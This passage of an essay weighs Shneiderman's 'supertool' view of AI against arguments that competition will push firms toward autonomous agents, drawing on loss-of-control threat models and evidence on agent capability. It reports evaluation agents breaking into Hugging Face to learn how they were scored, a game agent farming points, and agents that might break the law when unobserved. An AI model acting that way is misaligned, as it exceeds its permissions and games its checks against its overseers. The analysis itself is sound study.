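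As an alternative, Shneiderman (2026) proposes a new interface in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*. He points out that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles and that most users don't know about them, because the screen offers little more than an empty box. His design keeps the box and adds four columns of options. Someone applying for a job could type a request, tick "resume" under goals and "concise" under styles, and choose a tone and a format. They would only have to recognise what they wanted, not think of it unprompted. As the results came back, they could revise the request and use further panels suited to the task.

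This design returns to direct manipulation after more than forty years, and it would probably help with a job application. Shneiderman predicts that users would take on more ambitious tasks, but he reports no trial. The design mainly helps at the start of the work, when a person is deciding what to ask for, and offers less to someone who leaves an agent running for the afternoon. White hinted at this after the talk, when he wrote that questions of control especially interested him given AI's growing ability to handle "long-running, complex tasks".

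Shah accepted that "just a tool" correctly describes what AI is, but thought it might understate the practical stakes. He argued that AI systems, unlike hammers, change what their users believe they know, sap their motivation to learn, and blur who deserves credit for the work, because companies deploy these systems as if they had agency. He thought "supertool" captured this better. He also suggested a competition to build a search interface that was useful and measurably better for learning than an empty box, as a fair test of Shneiderman's claims.

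Shneiderman himself supplied some evidence for Shah's objection. In the note that reported the keynote, *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2026) also highlighted research by Myra Cheng and colleagues on chatbots that flatter their users. People who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. Shneiderman was particularly interested in the finding that the answers made people less willing to accept responsibility for their actions. This finding is awkward for his programme, which relies on users to take responsibility for what their tools do.

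### Goals without intentions

Jakob Nielsen, a well-known usability specialist, expects superintelligence around 2030 and thinks people will stay in charge of it (Nielsen, 2026, in *UX Roundup*). Shneiderman's claim about intentions seems to invite this conclusion. Nielsen argues that evolution gave animals a drive to dominate and reproduce, but people designed AI, which therefore "has no desires, so it will do what it is told".

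The conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument for loss of control doesn't depend on whether a system wants anything. It requires only that the system select actions according to how well they advance some outcome, and try others when the first ones fail. A chess program has no desire to win, but it will still take its opponent's queen and block every escape, because it selects moves that lead to winning positions.

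An AI system can also cause problems by doing exactly what it is told. Struckman and Kupiec describe a program instructed to maximise its score in a racing game. It may drive in circles collecting coins that keep reappearing and never finish the course, because people gave it the wrong instructions. Although the Future of Life Institute's pause letter talks about "minds", the Institute has said that the danger comes from AI's competence, "not from how it feels, but what it does". The letter's argument would be the same if it said "systems" instead.

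Denying that machines have intentions doesn't answer Bostrom, but it is still useful against some bad arguments. It counts against both the fear that a computer will come to resent its owners and the comforting belief that a chatbot with a kind manner cares about anyone.

### Declining to build agents

A much better reply starts from Shneiderman's views on design and doesn't depend on any claim about minds. Developers add most of the agency that matters for loss of control. A language model that answers a question and stops has few ways of pursuing a goal. To turn it into an agent, someone has to feed the results of its actions back to it, connect it to other software, give it passwords and leave it running. People can decline to do any of these things, or can limit them with passwords that expire, a spending cap, or a rule that a person must approve anything irreversible.

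On this reading, vocabulary matters because engineers who say that AI "is becoming" agentic make a series of company decisions sound like a fact of nature. Calling the same product a supertool with too few controls makes it easier to ask who left those controls out. The reply also addresses the second step of Bostrom's argument, the decision to build systems that pursue goals.

It assumes that developers can tell when they have built such a system, but training might produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. Struckman and Kupiec recount that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the letter, asked Sébastien Bubeck, who had studied GPT-4, whether the model had developed internal goals of its own. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." Developers in that position can still limit what a system can do, but they can't be sure they haven't given it goals.

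In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

People who fear loss of control can point out that the agents together pursued an aim nobody had given them, which is true whether or not they had intentions. Shneiderman's supporters can answer that people at OpenAI chose to run so many agents with safeguards that failed, and that the word "motive" draws attention away from those people. Both readings fit the facts and are compatible. But the agents were taking part in a test, so a pause on dissemination of the kind Shneiderman favoured for ChatGPT would not have prevented the break-in.

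## Whether competition rewards autonomy

A company that declines to build agents may lose its customers to one that builds them. This objection to keeping AI as a tool works even if Shneiderman is right that machines have no intentions, because the pressure comes from people. It runs as follows:

1. Human direction costs time and money.
2. As AI improves, the person directing it adds less to the result.
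3. Companies that remove the person save the cost and gain customers.
4. Their rivals have to do the same or shrink.
5. So designs that keep people in control lose ground, even if everyone would prefer them.

### Tools that turn into agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* answers Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Writers on AI risk use the term "tool AI" for such systems, which answer or assist but don't act on their own. Gwern replied that people really want to get to their destination without driving, rather than to get good directions.

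Gwern's economic argument is mostly about delay. Suppose, to invent an example, that a task takes an hour, including six minutes for a person to check the result. Removing the check saves a tenth of the time, which hardly seems worth the risk. But if AI cuts the other 54 minutes to 5.4, the check takes up more than half of the total, and removing it would more than double the speed. If people account for a share *h* of the original time, improving the machine can't make the whole process more than 1/*h* times as fast, a rule known as Amdahl's law.

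Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, where the fastest firm takes the profit. Delay matters less in most businesses. A law firm with more contracts to check can hire more people, which costs money but doesn't slow down any one contract. Trading without people can also be risky. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost about $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The firm needed rescuing within days, and a rival took it over the following year.

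Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses which data to examine and which experiment to try next can learn more than one that must take the data it is given. When YouTube replaced a program that predicted the next video with one that learned from the effects of its recommendations, the lead researcher called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. The researcher also said the new program could "lead the users toward a different state", which was good for YouTube but not obviously good for the users.

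The evidence on intelligence is mixed. Language models learned most of what they know by predicting fixed collections of text, which is how a tool AI would learn. But reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from the results, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and an owner who doubts that may sensibly prefer a system that can't act.

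### Competition between companies and states

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) extends the argument from speed to safety. He expects companies to check an AI's work carefully at first and to stop after months or years without a correction. They would then give it vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, because rivals that do so are expanding. AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, and Hendrycks argues that these conditions are enough for natural selection. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will tend to do better.

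This is good evidence that some kind of selection will happen, but it doesn't establish what buyers will select for. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, the web browser Internet Explorer lost its users partly because it had a reputation for being unstable and vulnerable to attack, so competition rewarded safety. But customers could see that problem, and they would find it much harder to spot an agent that broke the law only when nobody was likely to notice.

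His argument is more convincing about war. A government that put the chance of losing control of automated weapons at 10 per cent, but was certain it would be defeated without them, could rationally take the risk, and so could its enemy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies which keep strict human oversight would probably become uncompetitive, even if the machines aren't selfish, and traces the effects on the rest of society. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need workers and taxpayers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters, and companies enriched by AI could use the money to influence the law. Employers would also stop training people for work they expected to automate, which would leave fewer people able to check the machines.

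On this account, people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Neither Bostrom's argument nor Shneiderman's covers this possibility. But the account relies on a chain of plausible incentives, and nobody has measured how strong most of them are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress.

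These writers were not answering Shneiderman. Gwern doesn't mention him, Kulveit and colleagues don't cite him, and Hendrycks writes about AI development in general. This matters most for Gwern, because the tools Gwern discusses only give information, while Shneiderman's supertools include cameras and dishwashers, which act without anyone approving each step. Competition threatens supertools only where keeping a person in control makes the work slower, more expensive or worse.

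### What a review is worth

At a hypothetical firm, an AI agent processes orders, and 3 per cent of them go wrong. If an employee reviews every order, at a cost of $30 each, only 1 per cent go wrong. For every hundred orders, the reviews cost $3,000 and prevent two failures, so the firm has a financial reason to keep the reviewer only if a failure costs it more than $1,500.

Now suppose the firm bears only half of the harm, and its customers or strangers bear the rest. The firm then gains by reviewing only if a failure does more than $3,000 of total harm. If a failure does $2,000 of harm, a $30 review prevents $40 of harm on average but saves the firm only $20. The firm will drop the review, and a rival that keeps it will have to charge more or earn less.

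If the law makes every firm liable for all the harm it causes, the threshold goes back to $1,500 for all of them, and no firm gains by dropping a review that is worth its price.

However, liability doesn't guarantee that a firm will keep a human reviewer. Suppose the agent improves until only 1 per cent of orders go wrong without a review and 0.5 per cent with one. Even for a firm that pays for the whole loss, a failure now has to cost at least $6,000 to justify the same $30 review. Dropping the review is reasonable when losses are ordinary, and Shneiderman allows less supervision for proven designs.

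Liability works worst for disasters, because a firm can't lose more than it has. Suppose each review also removes a one-in-ten-million chance of doing $10 billion of harm. Removing that risk is worth $1,000 per order to society, but only $10 to a firm with $100 million in assets. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the pause letter, more or less accepted this limit in an interview (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). Asked whether a lawsuit would come too late, he agreed that it would for "human-extinction level things". He still wanted clearer liability, because he thought penalties for lesser disasters would encourage a culture of safety and slow companies down.

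### Whether people still improve the result

The example assumes that reviewing reduces failures, which isn't always true. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

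That fits the competition argument well, since it suggests that people help until the machine overtakes them. Chess followed the same pattern. According to Gwern, grandmasters first used programs to catch their blunders, and later players mostly chose between moves that programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. In most of them, a person made a judgement with the AI's answer in front of them, which is very different from directing an agent for an afternoon. Only about a tenth of the results came from tasks in which people created something, and people and AI together did better on those.

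In a later trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what was wrong. Language models working alone from the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group.

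The trial is better evidence for improving the interface, as Shneiderman recommends, than for removing the person. As with the pain pump, a real patient is the only one who knows the symptoms, so no company could reach 95 per cent by leaving the patient out.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then. METR, which ran the trial, said in February 2026 that it was changing the design, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. If managers misjudge AI's help as these programmers did, companies could hand work to agents before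 the results justify it.

### What agents can do and who uses them

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from around an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The trend looks solid, because the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons, however, could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

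An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't show that it can safely run for 27 hours. It also doesn't show that the agent can do most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are mainly in software and come with clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. A company may not need a human reviewer if software can catch the agent's failures, but otherwise it needs one badly. Competition should therefore remove people first from work that software can check.

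Models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65 per cent of the marks in October 2026. By November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82 per cent. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to let them replace human reviewers yet.

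AI has also improved rapidly at freelance work, but its success rate is still low. In a test described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI's work with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 per cent.

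Consumers are adopting agents before the agents meet a professional standard. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Ramps Up Fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that users connect. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that people in the United States and Canada had set up more than 10 million accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta Puts Muse Agent at Heart of AI Strategy*.

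Having an account doesn't prove that someone has delegated anything important. But the figures support part of the case in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence. The page argues that laboratories make AI more agentic because this makes business sense and users want it.

### Paying for control

Buyers may want control as well. OpenAI advertises that in Codex, its programming product, GPT-6 Astra asks questions while continuing work that doesn't depend on the answers. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. OpenAI presumably mentions this because customers like it. The design keeps the person involved but reduces the effort of directing the model, which is the most promising answer to the competition argument. However, it relies on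 the model to identify which decisions are consequential.

Customers will pay for reliability that protects them, but they have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The law has to protect strangers, and it can, as when California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways although people wanted the rides. The audits and insurance that Shneiderman proposes could also help. If an insurer charged less for agents whose work is reviewed, firms would have a reason to keep a reviewer even if their customers didn't give them one. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that regulation may come too slowly, and that employers already face rules and taxes on human labour that have few equivalents for AI.

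Some researchers want less autonomous systems because they consider autonomy risky, whether or not such systems are the most profitable. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain data and answer questions about them, giving probabilities, but would not pursue goals in the world. It could also estimate the risk that an AI agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

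Neither paper shows that safer systems would win in a free market. The Scientist AI has its best commercial prospects as a guard, because a company could add one without giving up its agents. If it replaced agents, it would face Gwern's objection that systems that can't act will also be less capable. Eric Drexler, by contrast, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI built for narrow services could win economically. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but writes that "the pressure will always be there".

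### Whether rivals can slow down together

If every company had to keep its reviewers, none would be at a competitive disadvantage for doing so. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether rivals can agree on limits and enforce them.

The pause letter of 2023 is the best-known attempt. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no pause followed. Six months later Tegmark, an organiser of the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom". "So no company can pause alone," he said. This is the competition argument applied to laboratories. But Tegmark was reporting private conversations, and an executive who did not want to stop might find it convenient to blame the competition. A better test of their sincerity is whether they support rules that would bind everyone.

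Tegmark didn't think the race was inevitable. He told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make the subject respectable. He called for safety standards that companies would have to meet before going further, like those for new drugs. He also thought people exaggerated the problem of China, whose government has its own reasons to stop a company from building something that could overthrow it. That is a sensible point about superintelligence, but it is less reassuring about ordinary agents, which a government might welcome because they could increase growth or strengthen its army.

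By late 2026 some leaders of AI companies were asking for binding rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. Laboratories would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

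Such a wait would be substantial by METR's measure, since it would last more than half of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Amodei's proposal fits Tegmark's account, because a cautious laboratory would not have to slow down alone. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, explained the plan differently, calling it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI Leaders Beg* (December 2026). The two explanations are compatible, because a rule can reduce a real danger and also protect the companies that can best afford to follow it.

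Limiting how fast laboratories develop AI would do little to keep a person in charge of an agent already on sale, but it would be easier to enforce than a requirement for human control. Tegmark pointed out that few companies make the chips for the largest models and the data centres are visible from space. An inspector would find it much harder to tell whether the employee who approves an agent's orders reads them first. Gwern describes signs of the same problem in the American drone programme, where a shortage of pilots was slowly turning human control into a formality.
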